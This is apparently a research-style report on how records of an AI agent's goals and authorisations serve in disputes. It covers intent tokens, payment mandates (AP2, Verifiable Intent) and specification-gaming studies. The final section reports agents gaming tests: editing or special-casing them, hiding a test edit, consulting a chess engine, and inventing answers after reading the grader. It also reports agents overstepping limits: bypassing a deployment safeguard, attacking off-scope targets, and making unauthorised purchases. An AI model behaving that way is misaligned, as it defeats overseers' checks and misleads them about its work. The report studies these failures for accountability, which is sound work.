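*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) specifies a token whose "declared_intent" field holds a class of action, a scope and optional bounds. The example token authorises an agent to trade US shares between 09:30 and 16:00, with no order above $5 million. Before each action, a gate checks it against the token. The authorisation lasts 512 seconds by default. Williams has a patent application pending on the wider framework. The draft gives two expiry dates, 3 and 24 December 2026.

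*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) ties a token to one exact call. The issuer hashes the name of the tool, its parameters and its target. The service hashes the call it receives and refuses it if the hashes differ. Every decision, including a refusal, produces a signed receipt with a hash of the token and of the policy version that applied. Coetzee's proposal does not extend Transaction Tokens, a separate draft from the IETF's OAuth working group.

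In both drafts, "intent" means something narrower than a goal. An investigator could use Coetzee's token to prove that the agent declared, before sending the email, that it would send Ana a particular attachment, but not that Okafor wanted Ana to have the minutes. Coetzee acknowledges that the token does not test whether the declared intent is wise. With Williams's token, an investigator could show that a $6 million order broke the limit. But the token's required fields would not show whether the client wanted to speculate or to reduce risk, and an agent can do the wrong one with orders of any size. Payment protocols use similar signed limits for purchases.

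### The derived policy as evidence

A derived policy is useful evidence of how software interpreted a request. In most of these designs, a model writes the policy before the agent acts, without having read the material that might mislead the agent. If Carla never got the minutes and the permissions list only Ana and Ben, the mistake happened before the agent started work.

The policy can also contain errors made by the parser. Suppose the firm has two project teams and the parser picks the wrong one. The program then allows an email to the wrong people, and the log marks it "allowed". An investigator with only the policy would conclude that the agent had done as it was told.

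Published examples show how easily such errors arise. In the sample policy that Tsai and Bagdasarian print, the written reason limits replies to people on the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. The rule also requires the word "urgent" in the subject line, so the agent could not reply to an urgent email with a subject such as "Server down". Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, "perhaps automated", to check that reasons and rules match. Tiffany and colleagues describe a legitimate step that failed because the policy looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, when the database had "London Luxury". In another case, a misnamed parameter left the real parameter without a limit.

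Most of the benchmarks score what the agent did, not whether the policy matched the request. Zhu and Wang scored the parsing directly. On their 176 cases, a parser based on fixed rules identified the right kinds of action in 120, and an improved version did so in 152. Both versions narrowed the agent's authority in every case where they should have. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and real requests are messier. Zhu and Wang name the precision of the certificate as the main remaining bottleneck.

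Even a perfect translation of a request into permissions loses the request's aim. "Email Friday's minutes to the project team" and "Ask the project team to correct Friday's minutes" could produce the same five permissions. An agent that sent the minutes without asking for corrections would comply with the policy in both cases but fail at the second task. The request can't be recovered from the permissions, so the record has to keep Okafor's words next to them.

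Limits can also be lost when the system turns the policy into the credential that the agent presents. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system issues a credential that grants permission to send mail without specifying Alice or the summary. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and cannot check the missing limits. Zhou and Zhang therefore require that every effect the credentials and checks allow be among the effects the policy allows. An investigator needs the credential as well as the policy.

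Zhu and Wang offer useful labels for these entries: expressed intent (the user's words), inferred intent (the parser's reading) and authorised intent (what remains after the company's standing rules are applied). If Okafor asked for $600 of paper, the expressed and inferred intents would be $600, but the authorised intent would be $500, her spending limit. Their certificate also includes a hash of the request, the parser's confidence and an expiry time. Of all these designs, *TraceGrant* (2026) comes closest to recording why an action was allowed. Its ledger links each permitted action to the part of the task it serves, the evidence for its arguments and the remaining budget.

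Refused calls belong in the record too, because they show what the agent tried to do, which is evidence of the goal it pursued. But a single refusal may mean only that the agent chose a clumsy method or that the policy was too tight. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two actions per task with no attacker present, and the agent got past 84% of these blocks within one retry.

### Approval without reading

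Showing the policy to the person who made the request can catch a misreading. Okafor would notice the wrong project team at once if the screen listed its members. But Conseca's limits are patterns for matching email addresses, and she would be much less likely to spot an error in one of those. Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers ask for approval before the agent starts, and show the written reasons beside the rules. This helps, but a user who read only the reason in Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy would think they were approving a narrower limit than the one the software enforces.

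When Sapien blocks a call, it returns a refusal to the agent, which can try again. Its designers chose not to involve the user because passing on every blocked call would shift the burden of enforcement to the user. They accept that, as a result, the policy will permit deleting the wrong file if the user asks for it, and a vague request will produce a wide policy. They suggest a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions.

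Several of the tests estimate how much an attentive user adds. When Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. In the ReplanInject tests, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks against Trident succeeded if the user granted every request, and none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and the Trident tests used a simulated user, so neither result shows how a busy office manager would respond.

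There is reason to expect that users would approve requests without reading them. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. Nearly all the others were for steps the task required. A user who always clicked "approve" would be right more than nine times out of ten, even in tests where every run contained an attack. Attacks would be far rarer in ordinary use, so careless approval would almost never cause visible harm, and users would have little reason to start reading the requests.

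The most promising response is to ask users for approval less often. Progent does this by requiring approval only when a change expands the limits. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. They also recommend that systems show the limits clearly and record the version the user approved.

A goal record should include the text shown on the user's screen as well as the approved version, because the user may have seen only a summary. It should also include when the text appeared and when the user responded. If Okafor approved a list of three names after twenty seconds, that is fair evidence that she meant those three people. Approving forty rules in two seconds would be much weaker evidence of what she meant.

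## How payment protocols record what a buyer authorised

Maria Okafor's firm can check its own agent's orders against limits it already holds. A shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can do so only if the order comes with the buyer's limits and proof that the buyer agreed to them. Several payment protocols put both into a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay.

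Google announced one of these protocols, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed on 28 April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, that version introduced payments that an agent makes while the user is away, for example to buy tickets the moment they go on sale.

### From the request to the receipt

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles, though one company may play several. The shopping agent finds products and builds the order. The *trusted surface* is a screen that shows the user what the agent proposes and collects the user's consent. The merchant sells the goods, the credential provider (such as a digital wallet) supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge.

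The security section of AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. The trusted surface therefore must not use a language model, and all checking must run in deterministic code.

Every purchase needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either can be *open*, meaning that it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or *closed*, meaning that it authorises one particular purchase. A user who is present can look at the final order and sign closed mandates directly. If the user is going to be away, the process is longer:

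1. The user describes the task, and the shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows both drafts to the user, confirms who the user is, for example with a fingerprint, and asks for consent.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and the payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout mandate. The user can now leave.
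4. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs a statement of its contents and price.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's statement, which ties it to that order.
6. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks one against the other, and issues a payment token.
7. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandates, checks that the order fits the limits, and starts the payment.
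8. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt containing the hash of the closed mandate they acted on.

The buyer who told an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it would not have signed a mandate, so a retailer that required one would have refused the agent's order.

### A $199 shoe under a $200 limit

The sample mandates in AP2's documentation are for a gold "SuperShoe" in women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The limits and the purchase compare as follows:

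| Limit in the open mandates | What the agent bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One item, from a list containing only this shoe in this size | One pair of this shoe in this size | Pass |
| Order from Demo Merchant only | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| Pay Demo Merchant only | Demo Merchant | Pass |
| Pay no more than $200 | $199 | Pass |
| Pay only for an order under this checkout mandate | The hashes match | Pass |
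| Expires one hour after creation | The agent signed the closed mandates 13 and 19 seconds after the open ones | Pass |

A price of $201, a second pair or a different shop would each have failed a check. These checks happen before payment, so they can prevent a bad purchase as well as document it.

The documentation is less reliable about units. The shoe mandate gives its limit in cents, as 20000, as the rules for that field require. But the example printed beside those rules has a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. A payment service that followed the rules would read it as a limit of about one dollar.

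### "Only if it is on sale"

Suppose the buyer had also said "only if it is on sale", and $199 is the shoe's normal price. The agent buys it anyway. Every row of the table still passes, because none of the limits concerns a discount.

The agent could not have recorded the condition with the constraints that version 0.2 defines. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* lists two constraints on the order: the permitted merchants, and the permitted items with their quantities. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists eight on the payment:

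- who receives it
- which card or account pays
- which outside company, if any, starts the payment
- the range for a single payment
- a total budget
- how often the agent may pay
- the dates on which it may pay
- the checkout mandate to which the payment belongs

None of the ten can refer to an earlier price. The merchant's signed statement in the shoe example doesn't include one either, so nobody could tell from these documents alone whether the shoe was on sale.

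A buyer who knew the shoe normally cost $250 could use the $200 limit to get nearly the same effect as an instruction to buy only during a sale. But the limit would also allow a purchase after the shop permanently cut its normal price to $190, and an investigator who found only "$200" in the mandate would have no reason to think the buyer cared about a sale.

AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint if they specify its name, data fields and exact method of checking. Anyone defining "on sale" would have to decide which earlier price counts, how long the shop must have charged it, and who vouches for it, since a shop could raise its price one day and cut it back the next. An individual IETF draft proposes a family of constraints on the surrounding environment, such as the state of a market, which would rely on signed attestations. An attestation of the shoe's earlier price might work similarly.

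Adding a new constraint is safe because a merchant's software must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. The software can then ask for the buyer to come back and approve the final order. The buyer might miss the sale, but would not end up paying full price for the shoe.

A mandate can only partly record other ordinary requests. One of AP2's examples is a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, close to the main stage. The budget is easy to express, but "close to the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable tickets, which the agent may not be able to write before the tickets exist. These lists have no order of preference, so a mandate that accepts a red shoe or a blue one cannot record that the buyer wanted blue only if red had sold out.

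Okafor's limit of $400 per calendar month is also hard to express in AP2, because AP2's budget covers all the payments under a mandate, not the payments in each month. A monthly mandate with a $400 maximum per payment would allow only one order a month. Each order must also be "sufficiently separated in time" from the last, so an order on 2 April might not qualify if the previous one was on 30 March. The firm could avoid the problem by signing a new mandate every month, with a $400 budget and the first and last dates of that month.

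### The description that version 0.2 left out

Version 0.1 of AP2 had a place to record the user's request in ordinary language. A user who would be away during the purchase signed an *intent mandate*, which went to the merchant. The original specification lists a "Prompt Playback", the agent's understanding of the request, as part of this mandate. A published AP2 sample has a field named "natural_language_description" with the text "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size".

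The schemas confirm that this field has gone:

| | Version 0.1 intent mandate | Version 0.2 open mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Request in ordinary language | Yes, as the agent understood it | No field |
| Products | Optional product codes | List of acceptable items, with quantities |
| Merchants | Optional list | Optional list |
| Price | No separate field in the sample | Range for each payment; total budget |
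| Refundable goods only | Yes or no | No listed constraint |
| Expiry | Yes | Optional, ideally as short as the task allows |

In version 0.1, a buyer who insisted on returnable shoes could record this in the refund field. That field has since been removed, and the listed constraints give the buyer no way to record the requirement, even though the merchant's statement for the gold shoe includes 30-day returns.

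The old description had weaknesses as evidence because, like any restatement by an agent, it could repeat a misreading or be incomplete. The blogger ArthurChiao reproduces instructions from AP2's sample code that told the shopping agent never to put the user's guidance on price in the intent mandate. The sample warned users that the merchant would see the mandate, and a merchant that knows a buyer's maximum has little reason to charge less. In that sample, users still chose the product themselves. But the dispute table in version 0.1 lists going over budget as something the intent mandate could reveal, and a mandate written under those instructions would omit the budget.

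A description was also harder to enforce. In version 0.1's concert example, the merchant has three kinds of seat that fit the request and cannot tell which the user wants, so it may ask the user to choose or sell the cheapest. Version 0.2 would catch an unlisted ticket automatically, which is an improvement for the buyer. But an arbitrator reading "only if it is on sale" in an old intent mandate could have seen at once that the agent had disobeyed, while under the new mandates, the agent would appear to have followed its instructions.

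Google gave no reason for dropping the description when it announced version 0.2. One likely reason is the rule that only deterministic code may check a mandate, because such code cannot determine whether a shoe is "cool". Another likely reason is privacy. Both versions include a promise to protect the content of users' prompts, but version 0.1 sent the shop a paraphrase of the prompt. Both reasons are inferences from the design, and Google may have had others.

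Neither reason would prevent AP2 from keeping the description as evidence without asking the merchant to read it. Version 0.2 already lets an agent hide parts of a mandate from a company that does not need them. Under its documentation, the agent must still repeat back what it expects to buy, and the user must approve this, but the mandates have no field for storing what the agent repeated. According to the documentation's overview, the open checkout mandate captures the user's "constraints and goals", but the schema has fields only for the constraints.

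### Checking the documents in a dispute

If the buyer challenges the charge for the shoe, AP2 requires five checks before anyone relies on the mandates:

1. Verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done, including the signatures and every limit.
2. Compute the hash of the merchant's signed statement again from its text.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt contains the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
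4. Verify the payment mandate, using the hash from the checkout mandate to confirm that the payment was for this order.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt contains the hash of the closed payment mandate.

If all five succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". In the on-sale case all five succeed, and the mandates support the shop. The buyer would need the original conversation to show what the agent left out, and the company that runs the shopping agent may be the only one that has it.

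Collecting the documents could take some effort because different parties may hold them. The merchant and the shopping agent may have the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate may be with the agent, the credential provider, the network or the payment processor. A bank that starts with the payment mandate knows the amount and the payee but has to ask someone else what the buyer agreed to buy. AP2 notes that an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be very useful, but does not yet provide one. It also sets no retention period for any of these documents.

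The merchant's copy of what the user signed may be incomplete by design. If a user will accept either a red shoe or a blue one and the agent buys the blue, the agent reveals only the blue entry to the merchant and leaves a hash in place of the other. The merchant can still prove that blue was acceptable, but anyone who wants to see the rest needs the agent's full copy.

### Mastercard's three layers

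On 5 March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a compatible format that it developed with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, builds a chain of up to three signed layers:

| Layer | Who signs | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | User's identity, last four digits of the card, public key of the user's device | About 1 year |
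| 2, immediate mode | User's device | Final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | User's device | Limits on the order and payment, public key of the agent | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | Agent | Final payment, for the network; final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Each layer contains the public key that verifies the next one. In immediate mode, the user approves an exact purchase, such as three tennis balls for $5.99, and the agent only forwards the approval. In autonomous mode, the user might ask for a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse, and the agent chooses them. The agent's layer is split into two parts so that the network does not see the shopping list, but both parts contain the same hash of the order.

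The short lifetimes limit how a thief could use a stolen authorisation, but they do not determine how long anyone keeps a copy. A buyer who complains after six weeks will need the layer 3 authorisation, which expired within minutes of the purchase, and the keys to verify it.

In Verifiable Intent, software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are descriptions that only inform the reader. If a buyer asked for a blue racket and the mandate mentioned blue only in a description, a green one would presumably pass the software's checks. The signed description would still help the buyer afterwards, because an arbitrator could compare it with the order. But the specification provides for descriptions of the product, not of the whole request, so a condition such as "only if it is on sale" has no obvious place in it.

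The record captures a consumer's instructions only as far as somebody has turned them into limits and product descriptions. Fourez (2026) makes a broader claim in Mastercard's publicity, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writing that the record captures "the consumer's specific instructions" and gives all parties a clear audit trail for resolving a dispute quickly and fairly. According to a summary by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in without passwords, no single participant sees the full record. A fair resolution would therefore depend on several companies producing their parts of it.

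### What a valid signature proves

A valid chain of mandates proves that particular keys signed particular texts, that the texts have not changed since, and that the purchase met their limits. This is enough to resolve some disputes. A buyer who signed for the gold shoe could not plausibly claim to have authorised no purchase, and a shop that charged $250 could not claim that the mandate allowed it.

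AP2 allows either the user or the company that provides the agent to sign a mandate. In the first arrangement, a bank or another trusted issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the user's own key signs the mandate. In the second, the provider obtains the user's consent on its own trusted surface and signs with the provider's key. The signature then records the provider's claim that the user agreed, not the user's own signature. The open mandates in the shoe example were signed with a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1", so this sample follows the second arrangement. A buyer who blamed the provider's agent for the purchase would face evidence signed by the provider itself.

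A signature from the user's device does not identify the person holding the device. To handle stolen accounts, AP2's first version relied on separate evidence about how the user had logged in and signed.

A signature also does not show that the limits matched the request, and AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. However, the trusted surface shows the user the limits the agent wrote, so an attentive user can correct a wrong figure.

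Each acceptable item in an AP2 mandate has a product code and a title, but the matching rule uses only the code. A confused or hijacked agent could put the title "Red Style" next to the code for the blue shoe. The user would read "Red Style" and sign, the agent would buy the blue shoe, and the merchant's check would pass. An arbitrator could detect this by comparing the title the user approved with the merchant's statement, so the titles are worth keeping even though they don't affect matching.

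The agent may also choose badly within the limits. AP2 accepts that planted text could steer an agent towards a poor product, and relies on the limits to contain the damage. With a $200 limit, the buyer could lose up to $200 on a bad purchase that passes every check.

Finally, the documents for one purchase do not show whether it was the only one. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to use an open mandate for a second order unless somebody has rejected the first, but it relies on the agent's own software to obey this rule. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to refuse overlapping orders but does not require them to. If the agent placed two orders for the gold shoe, the documents for each could pass all five checks, and only someone with both sets would see the mistake.

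### Who decides the dispute

Both specifications leave dispute resolution out of scope. For card payments, the existing process is the chargeback, in which the cardholder asks the bank to reverse a charge, the merchant can contest this with evidence, and the network's rules decide who bears the loss. AP2's first version was deliberately designed to fit that process, with mandates as additional evidence for the merchant. It suggested how to treat some common cases:

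- The agent picks blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the final cart. The signed cart shows the blue shoes, which supports the merchant.
- The agent buys something outside the signed intent mandate while the user is away. Comparing the mandate with the order shows the discrepancy, which supports the user.

The on-sale shoe would have been an example of the second case under version 0.1 if the agent had written down the condition. Under version 0.2, the purchase is within the mandate, so the comparison shows no discrepancy.

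The suggestions are not binding, and AP2 states that every payment network will define its own liability contracts. It also proposes that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the bank that issued the card, and on the agent only when an important decision by the agent proves wrong. Its example is a takeover of the agent's account by a fraudster. The agent's developer is not among the parties usually held responsible, even though in the on-sale case the user gave a clear instruction, the merchant honoured a valid mandate and the agent made the mistake. A buyer who loses under a network's rules may still have a claim under consumer law.

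The technical work has moved to the FIDO Alliance. Google donated AP2 to the alliance on the day it released version 0.2. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group on payments will review and develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair that group, according to the FIDO Alliance. A second group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents. AP2's documentation still described version 0.2 in August 2026.

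Neither company's announcement gives figures for purchases or disputes. Google instead refers to growing industry support, and Fourez quotes executives from eight companies who welcome Verifiable Intent. Mastercard planned to build the format into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the months after March. AP2's sample agents use simulated payment providers. The most useful figure from real use would be the share of disputes in which every mandate was valid but the buyer still objected, because those are the cases in which a fuller record of the request could change the result.

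## What specification-gaming cases show about recorded goals

The full-price shoe passed every check in its mandate because the agent had left out the buyer's condition that it be on sale. In specification gaming, the agent instead exploits the check itself. Experiments on such cases show which entries an investigator needs to decide whether the fault lay in the target or the agent.

### The aim and the measure

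The agent described earlier deleted 2,000 files after a manager told it to get the number failing a format check down to zero. Suppose the folder held 10,000 files and the agent had time to repair 1,500 of the 2,000 that failed. The manager's measure, V, subtracts one point for every file in the folder that fails the check. The true aim, U, adds one point for every file in the right format, subtracts one for every file lost, and ignores files that survive in the wrong format.

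| Action | V | U |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2,000 | 8,000 |
| Repair 1,500 files | −500 | 9,500 |
| Delete the 2,000 failing files | 0 | 6,000 |

Deletion scores highest on V and lowest on U. A better measure would also subtract a point for each missing file. Deletion would then score −2,000, and repair would score higher. But an agent could still replace each failing file with a blank page in the right format, which would score 0 on the new measure too. Such gaps are very hard to avoid. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy is "unhackable", meaning there is nearly always some way to raise V while lowering U.

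The record can't store U, but it can store the stated task and the grader, which is the test, formula or judge that decides whether the agent succeeded. In the file example, the manager's sentence served as both. When the two are separate, an agent can pass the grader's check but still fail the task.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case of an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners by reinforcement learning. The agent had no instruction in words, only a reward. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who collected many examples of specification gaming, explained in a post for Google DeepMind (2020) that the designers intended the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over.

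A log of the boat's steering would show that it went in circles, and the reward formula would explain why. A reader would also need to know the intended goal to recognize that anything had gone wrong.

Someone reading the formula could even find the fault in advance. The green blocks gave a shaping reward, which rewards partial progress so that an agent learns faster. Krakovna and colleagues note that a shaping reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, a potential-based reward would give the boat points for moving forward along the track and take them away for moving back, so going in a circle would earn nothing.

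### Tests that contradict the task

Current agents usually have both a written task and a grader, so researchers can make the two disagree and see which one the agent follows. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct program could pass them all. Any agent that passes has therefore departed from the written task. In one task, the agent has to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks contain two contradictory tests, such as a pair that requires a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

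GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that had one altered answer and came from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, counted the test's calls to a function to return a different answer each time, or returned an object that would register as equal to anything. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 altered the function that measures time to trick the scoring system.

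A log of actions and results would show that the agent wrote code, ran the tests and passed them all, just as it would if the agent had done the task properly. A reader who also had the code might notice that one line was odd, but would need the written task to know that 3 was the wrong answer.

The researchers then gave agents four versions of the instruction, all of which forbade modifying the tests. The loosest began with "Implement the function according to the provided specification and pass all tests." The second left out the requirement to pass all tests. The third added that "a correct implementation is more important than passing flawed tests" and asked the agent to point out such tests. The strictest told the agent to stop when it found a flawed test, and not to "carve out the code" to pass. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 1% under the strictest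 version and as high as 92% under the others.

On these tasks, an agent can't meet the loosest instruction because it can't both follow the description and pass all the tests. It is fair to call a silent workaround cheating, since the agent could have reported the problem. But the person who wrote "and pass all tests" encouraged the workaround, and a record that kept only "implement the function" wouldn't show that person's part in it.

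### What a record of actions catches

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench to test how much an observer can learn from records the agent cannot edit. The study ran each agent in an isolated container and recorded every tool call in a log outside the container. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 90 tasks in which one test had an altered answer, always by writing code to fit the faulty test.

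Fixed rules that checked calls, file changes and network use caught 27 of 55 cheats by three Claude models, while a language model acting as judge caught all 55. The rules missed, for example, code that returned zero whenever an input was zero, which looks like ordinary programming.

In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible test with one that always passed, ran it, and put the original back. The final files showed no trace of the edit, so the log of calls was the only evidence of it.

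A record of actions alone can also make an agent look worse than it was. In a pilot with a small model, a label based only on the host's record marked 9 of 12 runs as falsely reporting "done". In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report, and its instructions had not forbidden the edit. When Ghosh forbade edits and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Editing the test would produce the same log entry under either set of instructions, but would violate only the second.

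### One sentence can change the result

Chess gives the clearest example of how much wording matters. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test in which an agent plays an unnamed opponent and can access a chess engine on the same computer. The grader counts asking that engine for a move during the game as cheating.

The original prompt described the test as a measure of the agent's "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". The researchers changed this phrase to "chess ability with other players" and nothing else. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, over 20 games with each prompt. Phan and colleagues argue that the original wording set an obviously impossible task and left the agent unsure what was expected. A log of only the agent's actions would show the same request to the engine under either prompt, and a summary such as "play chess against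 a strong opponent" would fit both.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for example by offering malicious code to a simulated open-source project. Astra did this far less often when the stated scope explicitly ruled out internet access.

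The table puts these results beside others from the same studies.

| Study | Model | Change in wording | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | Looser guidance to the strictest | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3 | Looser guidance to the strictest | Over 85% | 33% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Added "This session is recorded." | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
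| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Added "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Phan and colleagues, chess | GPT-6 Astra | "Best-in-class chess algorithms" to "other players" | 90% | 15% |
| Phan and colleagues, chess | Claude Fable 5.1 | The same | 30% | 0% |
| Phan and colleagues, ten kinds of task | GPT-6 Astra | Added "Don't cheat!" | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Phan and colleagues, ten kinds of task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Added "Don't cheat!" | 74.9% | 58.9% |
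| AISI, in the system card | GPT-6 Astra | Scope explicitly excluded the internet | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 |

Adding "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" cut Astra's average from 47.4% to 4.2%, but Gemini's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five models in text-based games, reports that instructions to obey the rules reduced gaming without eliminating it, while prompts that put the model under stress had only a marginal effect. Nobody can reliably predict which words will matter to which model, so the record has to include all of them.

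The record also has to include instructions the user never saw. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy on when to ask for confirmation, such as before a purchase. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it. For Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%.

These rates over many runs can't prove why an agent took a shortcut on one occasion. Astra still consulted the engine in three of the 20 games with the new prompt. But the rates show that a paraphrase can leave out the words that made a shortcut more likely.

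### Keeping the grader as well as the task

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In the data-entry setting, the user asks the agent to complete some tasks and save the answers in a results file, but the file describing one task is empty. The agent learns that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right basic format.

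In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It opened the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary. A log of actions would show that it read some files, wrote the answers and passed the check. A record of the task would be enough for an investigator to see that the summary had no source. From the grader, the investigator could also see why an invented summary passed, and that the check could be changed to accept "the article is missing" as an answer, a repair that retraining the model would not provide. Telling agents to skip tasks they could not solve brought the rate of invented answers to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

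Sometimes a reviewer can tell that an agent failed honestly only by reading the grader's code. In one CheatBench task, the agent must count the pieces of a jigsaw by eye, without computing with code. The researchers deliberately wrote a grader that rejects the true count, which is around 1,000, and accepts an unrelated eight-digit number hidden in the agent's surroundings. An honest agent is therefore marked incorrect every time, while one that finds the hidden number is marked correct. Anyone who judged the agents from the task and the log, without the grader's code, would rate the cheating agent above the honest one.

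Tasks and graders also conflict by accident. Ghosh used unaltered tasks as a control, and the judge flagged five of 202 supposedly honest passes. In three of the five, the agent had fitted its code to a control task's test, which unintentionally contradicted the task's description. A firm that writes thousands of automatic tests will probably have some contradictions like this.

An agent's behavior can also depend on the grader used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports on four models trained on coding tasks whose rewards they could obtain by cheating. The training prompts ranged from requesting the cheats to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it. In a second setting, the models learned about the testing system from earlier training documents, and cheating emerged even though the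 prompt never mentioned it. A record of the prompt would show a ban on cheating or no mention of it, even though training rewarded cheating. Only the model version in the goal record would lead an investigator to that reward.

### Telling five faults apart

When an agent has done something its principal objects to, the entries in a goal record can often narrow down the cause.

| Explanation | Entry that distinguishes it | What an investigator would find | Who has to answer first |
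|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty specification | Exact words, and the grader if there is one | The words themselves call for the harmful result, or the task and the grader demand different things | Whoever wrote the task or the grader |
| Gaming of a sound instruction | Exact words beside the grader | The words rule out the action, but it raised the score | The developer whose model took the shortcut, and the deployer if it left the grader open to tampering |
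| Injected instruction | Material in context, with the channel it came through | Text from a source with no authority asked for the action | The attacker, and the deployer that gave the agent the access |
| Drift | Versions of the goal beside dated actions | The agent complied at first and later stopped, with no new version in force | The developer, or the deployer if its software had dropped the instruction |
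| Honest error | The agent's restatement and the material in context | A misreading or a wrong fact explains the action, which did nothing for the score | The developer, whoever supplied the wrong fact, or the author of an ambiguous request |

The case of the deleted files belongs in the first or second row, depending on the manager's wording. "Get the number of failing files down to zero" permits deletion, so the specification was faulty. If the manager had written "repair the files that fail", and a program had then counted the remaining failures, the instruction would have been sound and the agent would have gamed it by deleting the files.

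### Cases the table cannot separate

The first two rows can both be true. An agent told to follow the description "and pass all tests" had a faulty specification, but it also hid the conflict instead of reporting it. OpenAI gives a similar example from a simulation of its own staff's coding tasks, in which a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI classed this as serious misbehaviour, but the user had asked for the result that the safeguard existed to prevent. The record could show this conflict without settling how to divide the blame.

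Some expectations are missing from the record because nobody stated them. In a CheatBench writing task, an interviewer asks the agent to match or beat another candidate's story, which the agent can find on the computer. The prompt does not forbid reading it, but Phan and colleagues count doing so as cheating because anyone in an interview would understand the rule. They had good reason not to state it, since that would warn the agent that someone might be checking. If the record contains the full prompt, an investigator can quote the words about an interviewer assessing the agent's writing ability, which a summary such as "write a story" would omit. The investigator would still have to judge whether those words amount to a prohibition.

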